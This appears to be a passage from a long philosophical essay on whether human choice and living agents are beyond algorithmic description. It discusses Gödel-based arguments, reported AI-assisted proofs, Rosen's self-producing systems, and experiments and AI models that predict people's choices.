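EAT avoids such paradoxes because its notion of truth does not apply to sentences that are themselves about truth. Penrose's new argument needs a notion without this restriction. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) therefore examines the argument in another system, DTK, which has unrestricted notions of both truth and provability. DTK also proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it, and DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Strengthening the axioms about what the mathematician can prove does not change this. Koellner also gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help. These results make Penrose's approach unlikely to succeed, though they do not rule out an argument based on entirely different assumptions.

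### Can a system prove its own consistency?

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) disputes the usual reading of the second theorem. He accepts that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Con(PA), the sentence stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in that system. But he denies that this sentence expresses exactly what consistency means.

Artemov's reason is that the axioms of Peano arithmetic hold both for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on and in "non-standard" structures, which also contain infinitely large elements. In these structures, the phrase "no number" in a statement of consistency covers the extra elements too. In some of them, an infinite element satisfies the formula for encoding a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. He instead represents consistency, as he thinks the German mathematician David Hilbert understood it,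 by an infinite series of sentences, one for each ordinary number *n*, stating that *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1.

Artemov shows that Peano arithmetic has a *selector proof* of this series. A selector proof consists of an algorithm that constructs a proof of the *n*-th sentence for any given *n*, and a single proof in Peano arithmetic that the algorithm always succeeds. If *n* encodes a proof, the algorithm finds the most complex sentence in it and defines truth for sentences up to that complexity. Peano arithmetic can define truth for each level of complexity, though not for all levels at once. The algorithm then shows that the axioms in the proof are true and that every step preserves truth, so the proof cannot end in 0 = 1.

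The standard notion of proving consistency requires the system to prove one general sentence, whereas Artemov's requires it to prove every instance and also prove that it can do so. Peano arithmetic cannot derive the general sentence from this. Without a further restriction, Artemov's notion would admit a trivial algorithm that, if given a number that encoded a proof of 0 = 1, would use the contradiction to prove whatever it needed. Artemov therefore requires the algorithm to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He points out that the standard approach also relies on informal judgement about which sentences express consistency.

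Artemov's result weakens Lucas's claim that a consistent machine cannot conclude that it is consistent. It does not dismantle the Lucas–Penrose argument, contrary to Artemov's claim, because Lucas needs only one true sentence that the machine cannot produce, and Con(PA) is still such a sentence for Peano arithmetic. A more damaging objection is that people may not know whether a machine's Gödel sentence is true.

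### AI proofs of famous theorems

The Riemann hypothesis, Koellner's example of an unsettled question, is now a theorem. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

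Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so someone who believes in special human insight could say the decisive ideas were partly his. OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, which Scientific American reported in September 2026, is a clearer case because the company's own model produced it. Lean has certified that proof too. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this, but even if people supplied the method, a program turned it into a complete proof.

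A trained AI model on a digital computer carries out an algorithm, possibly with random steps, so these results refute the idea that proving theorems of this kind takes an insight that no algorithm can replace. This was already clear in principle, because an exhaustive search would eventually find both proofs. The AI systems showed that an algorithm can find such proofs in a practical amount of time.

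One could object that the models lack understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that we now know the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing how or why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. But not all AI proofs are this opaque. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof of that weaker statement.

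AI proofs do not refute the claim about the idealised mathematician. That claim concerns everything a mind could ever prove, and for any finite set of theorems, there is an algorithm that produces them. Lucas wrote in 1961 that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate all of it. People have also proved only finitely many theorems so far, so those theorems are no evidence that human mathematics is uncomputable.

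### From mathematical insight to choice

Suppose no algorithm could match the idealised mathematician. She might still order tea every day, and a one-line program could reproduce her orders. To show that ordinary decisions are uncomputable, we would also have to show that people use their uncomputable insight in making them, and that the outcomes depend on it across an unlimited range of situations. Swinburne notes a related gap in Lucas's argument. Even a complete model of a person's beliefs would not predict the person's acts unless it also showed when the person acts on those beliefs. A model could therefore omit someone's belief in a Gödel sentence and still correctly predict every drink they order.

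Lucas later made a more modest claim about action. We can treat the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic as either true or false without contradicting the axioms, yet only "true" is reasonable. He infers that an act can be reasonable without following a rule or being random, and he thinks this leaves room for creativity. But the question of whether the Gödel sentence is true has a correct answer, and a mathematician who sees it is not free to decide otherwise. A choice between tea and coffee may have no correct answer, and a libertarian wants the customer to be able to choose either.

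Penrose tries to connect insight with the rest of mental life through physics. In the 1990s he and the American anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum superpositions form in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside nerve cells. They hypothesise that gravity makes each superposition collapse to a single state after about *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the superposed states. They hold that these collapses produce moments of consciousness, and that the results are neither random nor computable. Lucas considers quantum collapse and the mind to be separate problems.

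The hypothesis remains speculative. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a warm brain would destroy such superpositions within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too soon to affect the firing of a nerve cell, although Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported no sign of the radiation that the simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) list both quantum properties and abilities beyond Turing machines among 14 objections to the idea that digital computers could be conscious, without taking a side. Nobody has written down an uncomputable law of collapse that an experiment could test. In standard quantum mechanics, collapse is random, with probabilities that a Turing machine can calculate, so even finding long-lived superpositions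 in microtubules would not show that the brain does anything uncomputable.

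## Are living agents beyond algorithmic description?

Penrose and Hameroff look for an uncomputable process in the quantum physics of nerve cells. Other researchers look instead at how living things are organised, and extend the claim to organisms without nerve cells. On their view, even a bacterium swimming towards sugar does something that no algorithm can completely describe.

Writers make three different claims about living agents, often in similar words. The first is that an organism's behaviour is *not computable*, so no algorithm gives the right output for every possible situation. The second is that people *do not know organisms well enough to model them*, so nobody can write a suitable algorithm even if one exists. The third is that living *is not itself a computation*, even if a program can simulate it. A program can calculate a planet's orbit, for example, although the planet calculates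 nothing. Only the first claim would put choice beyond Turing machines.

### Picking out what matters

Before a café customer can compare drinks, they have to notice the menu and ignore the number of chairs, the colour of the walls and almost everything else in the room. If smoke comes out of the kitchen, the menu stops mattering. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call this process of picking out what matters *relevance realisation*, and argue that it cannot be an algorithm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

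1. An algorithm can solve only a well-defined problem, with a goal, a set of options and rules for getting from one state to the next.
2. The real world does not present itself as a well-defined problem. Indefinitely many features of a situation might matter, and those that do matter have no property in common across all situations.
3. Suppose that another algorithm turned the situation into a well-defined problem. Choosing the relevant features would then be a problem of its own, which would need its own list of features to search, and so on without end.
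4. Organisms do pick out what matters, so they do not do it by algorithm.

They add that rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because an organism has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it knows which rule applies.

Their simplest example suggests how the regress can stop. A bacterium changes how often it switches direction, and so drifts towards nutrients and away from toxins. Evolution has given it a way of detecting certain chemicals and responding to them, so it never searches a list of everything in the water. A program can start with built-in detectors and responses too. Jaeger and colleagues object that a programmer has to supply these, whereas an organism's goals come from its own struggle to stay alive. But whether an algorithm can produce some behaviour does not depend on where the algorithm came from.

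Step 2 shows at most that no single method finds the relevant features in every possible situation. Organisms have no such method either, since a bacterium can follow sugar into danger. Anyone who infers from step 2 that a particular organism is not an algorithm makes the same mistake that people make with Lloyd's theorem about predictors.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their reasoning with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel constructed, for each system, a specific sentence that the system cannot prove, but Jaeger and colleagues do not describe any specific behaviour that no program can produce. They accept that programs can imitate relevance realisation and deny only that the imitation could ever be complete.

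They also say their account requires no new forces or laws of physics. If the known laws are computable, apart from random events, a program could in principle simulate every molecule in the bacterium and therefore its swimming, even if nobody can define "relevant" exactly. They answer that nobody can specify an organism's future possibilities in advance, and that it makes no sense to ask whether organisms are computable if no one can completely formalise them. This may be consistent, but it gives up the claim that organisms are uncomputable, because only a precisely defined function, such as the one that gives the answers to the halting problem, can be uncomputable.

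### Uses that nobody can list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) applies similar reasoning to *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers an agent. Affordances depend on the agent as well as the object. For example, a person can drink from a coffee mug, a rodent can hide behind it and an insect can land on it (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022, *Computational models of affordance for robotics*).

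Roli and colleagues give the example of a car's engine block, which can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. They argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance, and that one use does not follow logically from another. A planning program would find the coconut use only if it had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only as their design allows. A person with sticky tape and a cutter can escape those limits, but Roli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, add that set theory does not apply to affordances, so no theory based on it could deduce how life will evolve.

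However, a program does not need a list of uses. Given enough time, it could print every English sentence of up to a thousand letters, including descriptions of almost any use a person could think of. The hard part is recognising the good uses, which it could do by simulating the physics. A simulation that included the block's weight, hardness and shape would show the coconut breaking, even if the program had no rule about coconuts.

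Roli and colleagues claim that an algorithm can find only properties that were at least implicit in its starting assumptions, so they would probably count the laws of physics as part of what the programmer supplied. But if the laws of nature are computable, everything an organism does, apart from chance, is implicit in the same way in those laws and its circumstances. The argument therefore assumes, without showing, that organisms are not governed by computable laws.

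They also hold that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, and cite Andrew Wiles's description of stumbling through dark rooms on the way to proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The AI proofs of 2026 count against this example.

### Categories that come from learning

Machine learning makes the idea of a fixed list of categories less convincing. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until the network responds to patterns that no programmer described. Roli and colleagues maintain that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that none of its actions arise from the history of its internal organisation. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, points out that a language model's weights and the text in its context window are both such a history. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a robot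 that would learn from experience which actions go with which perceptions, and could then use objects in ways it had never practised.

In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) describe a working example from experiments in which a search program evolved electronic circuits on a real chip to steer robots by sight. The circuits worked partly through indirect electrical effects that depended on the peculiarities of that chip. When the experimenters moved a circuit to another chip, or even to another part of the same one, it performed significantly worse. Because the program tested circuits physically instead of reasoning from a description, it had in effect found uses for physical properties that nobody had listed. *Emergence of Organisms* gives a similar but hypothetical example, in which a floor-sweeping robot gets a dent that happens to fit bumps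 in the floor and helps it reach its charging socket sooner.

Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They say a learning system still works inside a frame that its programmers supplied, if only indirectly. That is true, but people also learn with senses and drives they did not choose.

The remaining difference concerns goals. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. According to the notes for his interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he still regards relevance realisation as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Having something at stake may well matter for agency, but it would make organisms uncomputable only if self-manufacture were uncomputable, a claim made by the American theoretical biologist Robert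 Rosen.

### Rosen's self-producing systems

Rosen held that a living cell makes every internal component it uses to make things, unlike a car factory, whose machines make cars but not one another. He called a system like the cell *closed to efficient causation*, after Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about. The cell still takes in food and energy from outside.

In a simplified form of his model, metabolism is a function *f* that turns food *a* into products *b*. A repair function Φ uses the products to rebuild *f*. Something must also rebuild Φ, and Rosen closed the loop by letting the products do this too, by acting as a function on *f*:

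*f*(*a*) = *b*,  Φ(*b*) = *f*,  *b*(*f*) = Φ.

Each of *f*, Φ and *b* produces something and is itself produced, so we cannot define any of them without the others. Rosen concluded in *Life Itself* (1991) that algorithms can only approximate systems with such loops. Jaeger and colleagues call this a conjecture, though they also write that Rosen showed it rigorously. They note that if it is true, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false.

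Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied in 2009 by writing a system of this kind in the lambda calculus, Church's notation for computable functions, which works as a simple programming language. A function in this notation can take any function as its input, including itself, so circular equations like Rosen's have solutions. Ordinary programs can form similar loops. For example, three different programs can be written so that the first prints the complete text of the second, the second prints the third, and the third prints the first.

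A review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* points out that others have represented Rosen's systems in process algebra, a notation for processes that run side by side. *Closing the Loop* (2024) goes further and offers a computational model of self-constructing chemical systems as a basis for relevance realisation itself.

The 2009 reply refutes the claim that a closed loop of makers is inherently uncomputable. It does not prove that a real cell is computable, because a cell has many properties besides this loop. Longo is a critic of computational accounts of nature.

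The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who extended Rosen's model, describes a further difficulty, the *starting problem*. If every component needs the others to work, none can start first. But a cell inherits working components from its parent, and a simulation can also begin with all the components in place.

A defender of Rosen can answer that printing text differs from building a body, since the three programs need a computer that none of them made. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, similarly warn against confusing this kind of closure with feedback loops or recursive algorithms. A simulated cell produces no real proteins, which is a good reason to deny that living is itself a computation, but a program might still correctly predict everything a real cell does.

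### Does autonomy require a universal computer?

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* argues in almost the opposite direction. Instead of placing organisms beyond algorithms, Azadi tries to prove that every autonomous agent is Turing-complete, so that some questions about its future are undecidable. An agent counts as autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- Its internal states do not depend only on its immediate input.
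- Its own internal logic helps to generate its actions.
- It can read from and write to its environment.

A drinks machine that alternates between tea and coffee meets all three. It stores which drink it served last, uses this to select the next one, detects when someone presses the button, and fills the cup. Yet it needs only a few states, and anyone can work out what it will serve on the thousandth press.

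The proof fails for such machines. It matches the states of a universal Turing machine to states of the agent, the machine's rules to the agent's internal logic, and its tape to the environment. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the agent has enough states, follows those rules or has an environment with unlimited storage, so the construction shows only that an autonomous agent *can* be Turing-complete.

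The theorem also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, and its conclusion depends mainly on this assumption. If one goal is to complete any calculation that a universal machine can complete, the agent must be able to compute as much as that machine. Taken literally, the assumption is too strong, because another possible goal is to solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Azadi's next theorem, that autonomy implies undecidability, omits the assumption.

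A supporting lemma, that all questions about the behaviour of weaker machines are decidable, is false. For example, it is undecidable whether customers who run a program for *k* steps on day *k* will ever order coffee.

Azadi then argues that undecidability implies computational irreducibility. The proof considers the set of starting states for which a question about the agent's future is undecidable. This set is empty, because for any single starting state the question has a yes-or-no answer, which a one-line program can output. The conclusion is also false. Suppose a universal machine rests for 2ⁿ steps after its *n*-th working step. Whether it ever stops is still undecidable, but we can now take a shortcut, finding its state after a million steps by running only about twenty working steps.

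The definition of irreducibility causes another problem. It requires that, for almost every input *i*,

*K*(*P*(*i*) | *i*) ≥ *T*(*i*) − *c*,

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the output of process *P* from *i*, *T* is the number of steps that *P* takes, and *c* is a constant. This compares a program's length with a running time. Since *P* is itself a program, *K* can never be much greater than *P*'s own length, however long *P* runs. If *P* is 1,000 bits long and *c* is 1,000, a run of much more than 2,000 steps cannot satisfy the condition. Rule 30, the usual candidate for an irreducible process, is a very short program that can run for billions of steps, so it would not qualify.

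The same confusion affects Azadi's claim that an irreducible deterministic system adds new information at every step. Anyone who has the program and the starting state needs only the number of steps to specify the system's history. For a million steps, that number takes about 20 bits.

Azadi concedes that the framework often assumes unlimited resources. The paper also denies, citing Jaeger, that AI systems can have genuine autonomy. This conflicts with a definition that a drinks machine can meet. Even a correct version of the theorem would not show that agents are beyond algorithmic description, because an ordinary program can be Turing-complete.

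### Models that nobody can obtain

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that machines will never have general intelligence because science can only partially model complex systems, including brains. Their formal argument concerns *ergodicity*, the property that a process's average over a long time in a single case equals its average over all possible cases. Without this property, they argue, patterns learned from past data may not hold in the future.

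They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, while a typical player has about 52 pence. The gamble is not ergodic, yet a very short program with random steps can model it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are not so simple. That is fair, but it means that a lack of ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model.

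Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and initial conditions needed to model a complex system, which for a brain would involve roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles as well as its surroundings. This is a claim about what people can know, and they do not consider the system's dynamics uncomputable once known. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly thought their earlier book showed only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. Yet Landgrebe and Smith also write that processes nobody can model mathematically "are not computable", which uses "computable" in a different sense.

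A machine may not need a model of the brain to be intelligent, since evolution produced brains without one. Landgrebe and Smith expect learning systems to fail in situations that their training data did not cover, and they argue that AI test scores are poor evidence against this. For example, OpenAI examined 138 programming test problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that answers had leaked into training data. But leaked answers cannot explain AI proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is not a complex system in their sense, so the proofs do not show that machines can cope with everyday life.

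### Describing a system and being a computer

A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. A program could calculate the right valve position, but the governor just moves as its parts allow. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands use this example to distinguish between a system that people can describe computationally and one that carries out a computation. They think cognitive scientists have long treated the Church–Turing thesis as a limit on cognition, and so risk confusing a description of cognition with cognition itself.

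The distinction supports the view that a living agent need not be a computer. It does not show that anything about the agent is uncomputable, because the governor's motion is easy to calculate. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands accept this, and only conjecture that life or mind has an uncomputable ingredient. They add that nobody has demonstrated undecidability in nature, because every proof of it in a physical model relies on some form of infinity.

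The evidence offered for the conjecture is weak. When researchers tried to reproduce the evolved robot circuits with algorithms or simplified circuits, the copies behaved differently. But a copy can fail because it leaves out details of the chip, so researchers may simply not understand the circuits well enough to model them. Radioactive decay is also offered as evidence of uncomputability. An endless record of decays would almost certainly be uncomputable, like an endless series of coin tosses, but chance alone would explain this.

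Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands offer the conjecture partly to preserve choice. They argue that if every cognitive process is computable, each state mechanically leads to the next, so an agent cannot decide anything. They suggest that organisms might exploit an uncomputable disturbance in this chain, small enough not to destroy the order that life depends on. But under an uncomputable law like the one in Penrose's toy universe, an agent still could not decide anything. And if the disturbance is random, they do not explain how the organism, rather than chance, would determine the outcome.

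## Could any observation show that a choice was not algorithmic?

Even if some human choices are uncomputable, no record of behaviour can show this by itself. Suppose that researchers record every drink a customer orders over many years. However strange the record looks, it is finite, so an algorithm can reproduce it using a lookup table.

The record cannot show that the customer is an algorithm either. Two customers might place the same first 1,000 orders and then differ. One might order tea forever, as a simple program could, while the other's orders might follow the successive answers to the halting problem, which no program can compute. Nobody could use the record of the first 1,000 orders to tell which customer was which.

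One wrong prediction refutes a particular program, but infinitely many other programs will still fit. Suppose an observer has a list of all the programs that always give an answer, and predicts each order using the first program that fits the orders so far. The observer will eventually settle on a correct program if the customer's orders are computable, and will keep changing programs forever if they are not. But on any given day, the observer cannot know whether another change is coming. No algorithm could produce the observer's list, and E. Mark Gold proved in the 1960s that no algorithm can eventually find a correct program for every computable sequence.

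Searching for patterns can give strong evidence that choices were not random, but it cannot establish that they were. If a 200-bit program reproduces 1,000 yes-or-no choices, the person almost certainly did not make them by tossing a fair coin. If nobody finds a short program, the person might have tossed a coin, but a pseudo-random generator could produce a record that looks the same. Proof cannot settle the matter for long records either, because Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any sound system of axioms has a limit, *L*, such that the system cannot prove, for any particular record, that its shortest program is longer than *L* bits.

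### Checking an alleged oracle

Suppose somebody sells a box and claims that it solves the halting problem. We type in a program, and the box displays "halts" or "never halts". If "halts" is correct, we can confirm it by running the program until it stops. If the box displays "never halts" and the program stops, the box was wrong, but if the program is still running, we haven't confirmed the answer. We can sometimes prove that a program runs for ever, for instance when it contains an obvious infinite loop. But no reliable algorithm can find such a proof for every program that runs for ever, because we could then solve the halting problem by running that algorithm alongside the program.

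We could start by testing the box on questions whose answers we know. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a proof that every Turing machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. The box might be right about all of these roughly 17 trillion machines. But an ordinary computer could pass this test too, by running each machine for 47,176,870 steps and displaying "never halts" if the machine has not stopped.

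Asking the box harder questions does not remove the problem. Suppose that it is right about a million programs that nobody has studied. An ordinary program could match it if its designer had built in the number of those programs that eventually stop, which takes only 20 bits to store. It would run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, then report that the rest never will. This calculation might last longer than the age of the universe, so a box that answered in a second would be astonishing, but a program with a stored table of the million answers would be just as fast.

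A long run of successes could still give us some reason to believe the seller. The hypothesis that the box solves the halting problem is short and predicts every future answer, whereas a table of past answers predicts nothing new. If the box kept passing tests that its makers could not have prepared for, and a well-tested physical theory explained how it worked, scientists might reasonably accept it as an oracle, just as they accept other laws that go beyond the evidence. But this support depends on the seller naming the function that the box computes. People who claim that human choice is uncomputable usually name no function, so observers have no answers to check.

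### Key presses, brain scans and fruit flies

Researchers can measure how well they predict choices, even if the results cannot settle whether the choices are computable. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies against visitors and staff. It distinguished eight situations, based on whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice between them. It tracked what the person tended to do next in each situation. Against a player who chose at random, the machine would win 50% of rounds on average. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%, which would happen by luck less than once in a billion such contests.

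Aaronson's key-press program, which was right about 70% of the time, used the same weakness. People who try to be random avoid long repetitions and fall into habits. Aaronson recalls that the program was right only half the time for one student, who said he "just used his free will". The program would also have been right only half the time against a pseudo-random generator, which is itself a program.

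In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues looked for signs of a choice in the brain before the person was aware of making it. Fourteen volunteers lay in a scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A letter on a screen changed twice a second, and afterwards each volunteer reported which letter had been showing when they decided. A computer program later predicted which button the person had pressed from patterns of activity near the front of the brain up to ten seconds before the reported decision. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

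Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program could predict which button people would press about as well from their previous presses as from brain scans. The early brain activity might therefore partly reflect the last choice instead of preparing the next one. Even if it does influence the next choice, 60% accuracy is consistent with a slight leaning that the person can still overcome. The task also gave people no reason to prefer either button, so it is weak evidence about choices that people make for reasons.

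In 2007, Alexander Maye and colleagues studied spontaneous behaviour in fruit flies. They attached each fly to a sensor inside a plain white drum and recorded its attempts to turn. The flies kept turning although nothing in view changed, so the turns were not simple reflexes. Nor were they simple noise, because they came in clusters separated by long gaps. Such gaps would be very rare if a fly turned at random at a constant rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The timing of the turns also had a structure typical of nonlinear systems, in which small differences can grow.

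The researchers concluded that the fly's brain starts turns by itself. This is evidence that the behaviour has an internal source, but not that the source is uncomputable, because a simulated agent with nonlinear components produced a similar pattern. The experiment measured the structure of the turns rather than a success rate, so, unlike the button and coin games, it has no chance level.

### A model trained on ten million choices

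*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained further on records of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur learned from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then predicted the choices of the other 10% one at a time, given the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

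The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The geometric mean was about 64% for Centaur, 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original language model. Guessing between two options would give 50%, but the number of options varied. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also did well on some tasks outside its training data, including a test of logical reasoning.

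A low prediction score is little help in deciding whether a chooser follows an algorithm. In a study based on economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of the responses of an artificial agent with matched statistics, even though that agent was certainly a program.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by modelling how they approach a task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. It also outperformed them when given a false instruction always to answer "J". On two of the tasks, it did so even when its input contained only the person's earlier choices. Centaur did better with the original text, so it made some use of that text. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that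 Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise attribute much of its advantage to the way each choice depends on previous ones. Hagelbarger's machine relied on the same dependence seventy years earlier.

Other critics pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and respond with superhuman reaction times (O'Grady 2025, in *Science*). In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that language models without Centaur's special training could fit human choices about as well as Centaur on one standard task, when given information about how the task worked. They conclude that matching people's behaviour does not show that a model works as people do. They also leave open whether some mental functions are uncomputable, and note that a program might still approximate such functions. Centaur could therefore succeed even if the mind is uncomputable.

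### Simulating particular people

Centaur predicts how participants in general will continue a task. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours about their life and opinions. A language model then read the transcript and answered 177 survey questions as that person would. Guessing would have been right 27% of the time, and the simulations were right 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers. The simulations therefore matched the participants' original answers about 85% as often as the participants themselves did.

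*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that a revised version lowers the figure for interviews to 83% and gives 86% for simulations that combine interviews with survey answers. Simulations given only basic facts such as age and sex reached 74%, so most of the accuracy did not require an interview. For economic games, in which people chose how to divide or invest money, the correlation between simulated and real behaviour was only 66% of the correlation between people's two attempts.

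Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a broader test with 19 new studies. They simulated 1,784 people for whom they had answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale's range, so answering 6 for someone who chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They also measured how well the simulations captured differences between people on the same question, using a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

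| What the simulation used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Knowing hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person. Most people give fairly similar answers to many questions, so a model can score well by predicting a typical answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a method that predicts the average human answer for everyone. The averaging method was more accurate in all four datasets.

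Later results from 2026 are similar. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that simulations could reproduce the average results of experiments but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models did not reliably solve this. *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) found that simulations matched the overall spread of opinions about new products, but not the opinions of the particular people they represented. For personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports convincing individual predictions only in a few cases.

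### What the errors consist of

Someone who believes in an uncomputable will might look for it in the choices that these models get wrong. Ahn and colleagues analysed such errors using a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate the variation between people. About 61% of this variation was stable, and the other 39% changed between the two occasions. The language model explained about 5% of the total variation, or 9% of the stable part.

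The failure was partly due to the model. A standard statistical method explained 15% of the variation from the same personal records, although it could also learn from other people's answers to the same questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) also reports that selecting the relevant evidence from a person's survey raised a small model's share of exactly correct answers from 57% to 62%. Missing data probably matters too, since even the statistical method left about three quarters of the stable variation unexplained.

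Ahn and colleagues use the word "noise" for the part that changed, and assume that no predictor can explain it. This is reasonable for a predictor that has only the person's old answers, but one that also had data on how the person had slept might do better. An uncomputable will could contribute to this part, but so could a passing mood, random activity in nerve cells or a complicated deterministic process, and the two sets of answers are not enough to tell these causes apart.

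Successful prediction is no easier to interpret. A predictor that does better than chance has found a regularity, but this does not show that the person is a Turing machine. A heavily biased coin is also easy to predict, yet an endless sequence of its tosses would almost certainly be uncomputable. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) makes a related point against the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who argues that genes, upbringing and circumstances leave people no free will. Mitchell accepts that these influences shape behaviour statistically, but denies that they turn people into automata running a preset algorithm. He adds that people have to work out how to weigh their reasons in each new situation. However, a learning program can also adjust its weights as it runs.

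### Tests for an uncomputable will

Hashim and Srikanth, who describe free will as an infinite series of wills, propose an experiment. In their model, the physical state of the brain determines the probabilities of casual choices, and a deliberate effort of will shifts those probabilities. Researchers could estimate the original probabilities from the relative strengths of signals in a brain scan, then check whether people's choices depart from them when they concentrate.

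Suppose customers choose cake 70% of the time when distracted and 40% of the time when they think carefully. Hashim and Srikanth concede that concentrating may change the brain's own probabilities, in which case explaining the shift would not require a will outside physics. A more basic problem is that both percentages are computable. A program that considered its long-term health only when it had time would behave the same way. The experiment could show that deliberation affects choices, which few people doubt, but not that deliberation is uncomputable.

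They also suggest looking for violations of known physics. For example, the small change in voltage that makes a mouse move a whisker might involve energy that physicists cannot account for. A confirmed violation would show that known physics is incomplete, but the missing law might still be computable.

*Uncomputability and free will* is more pessimistic, concluding that free will in its sense is "experimentally inaccessible" and "not scientifically falsifiable". If neuroscientists traced an action back through the nerve cells, they would eventually reach a flicker of activity with no visible cause. It would look random, and they could not exclude ordinary physical chance. The paper allows that observers might find circumstantial evidence, and could rule out free will when visible causes fully explain an act. The second concession fits badly with the paper's Saint, who has the strongest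 free will but always does what a computable moral understanding recommends.

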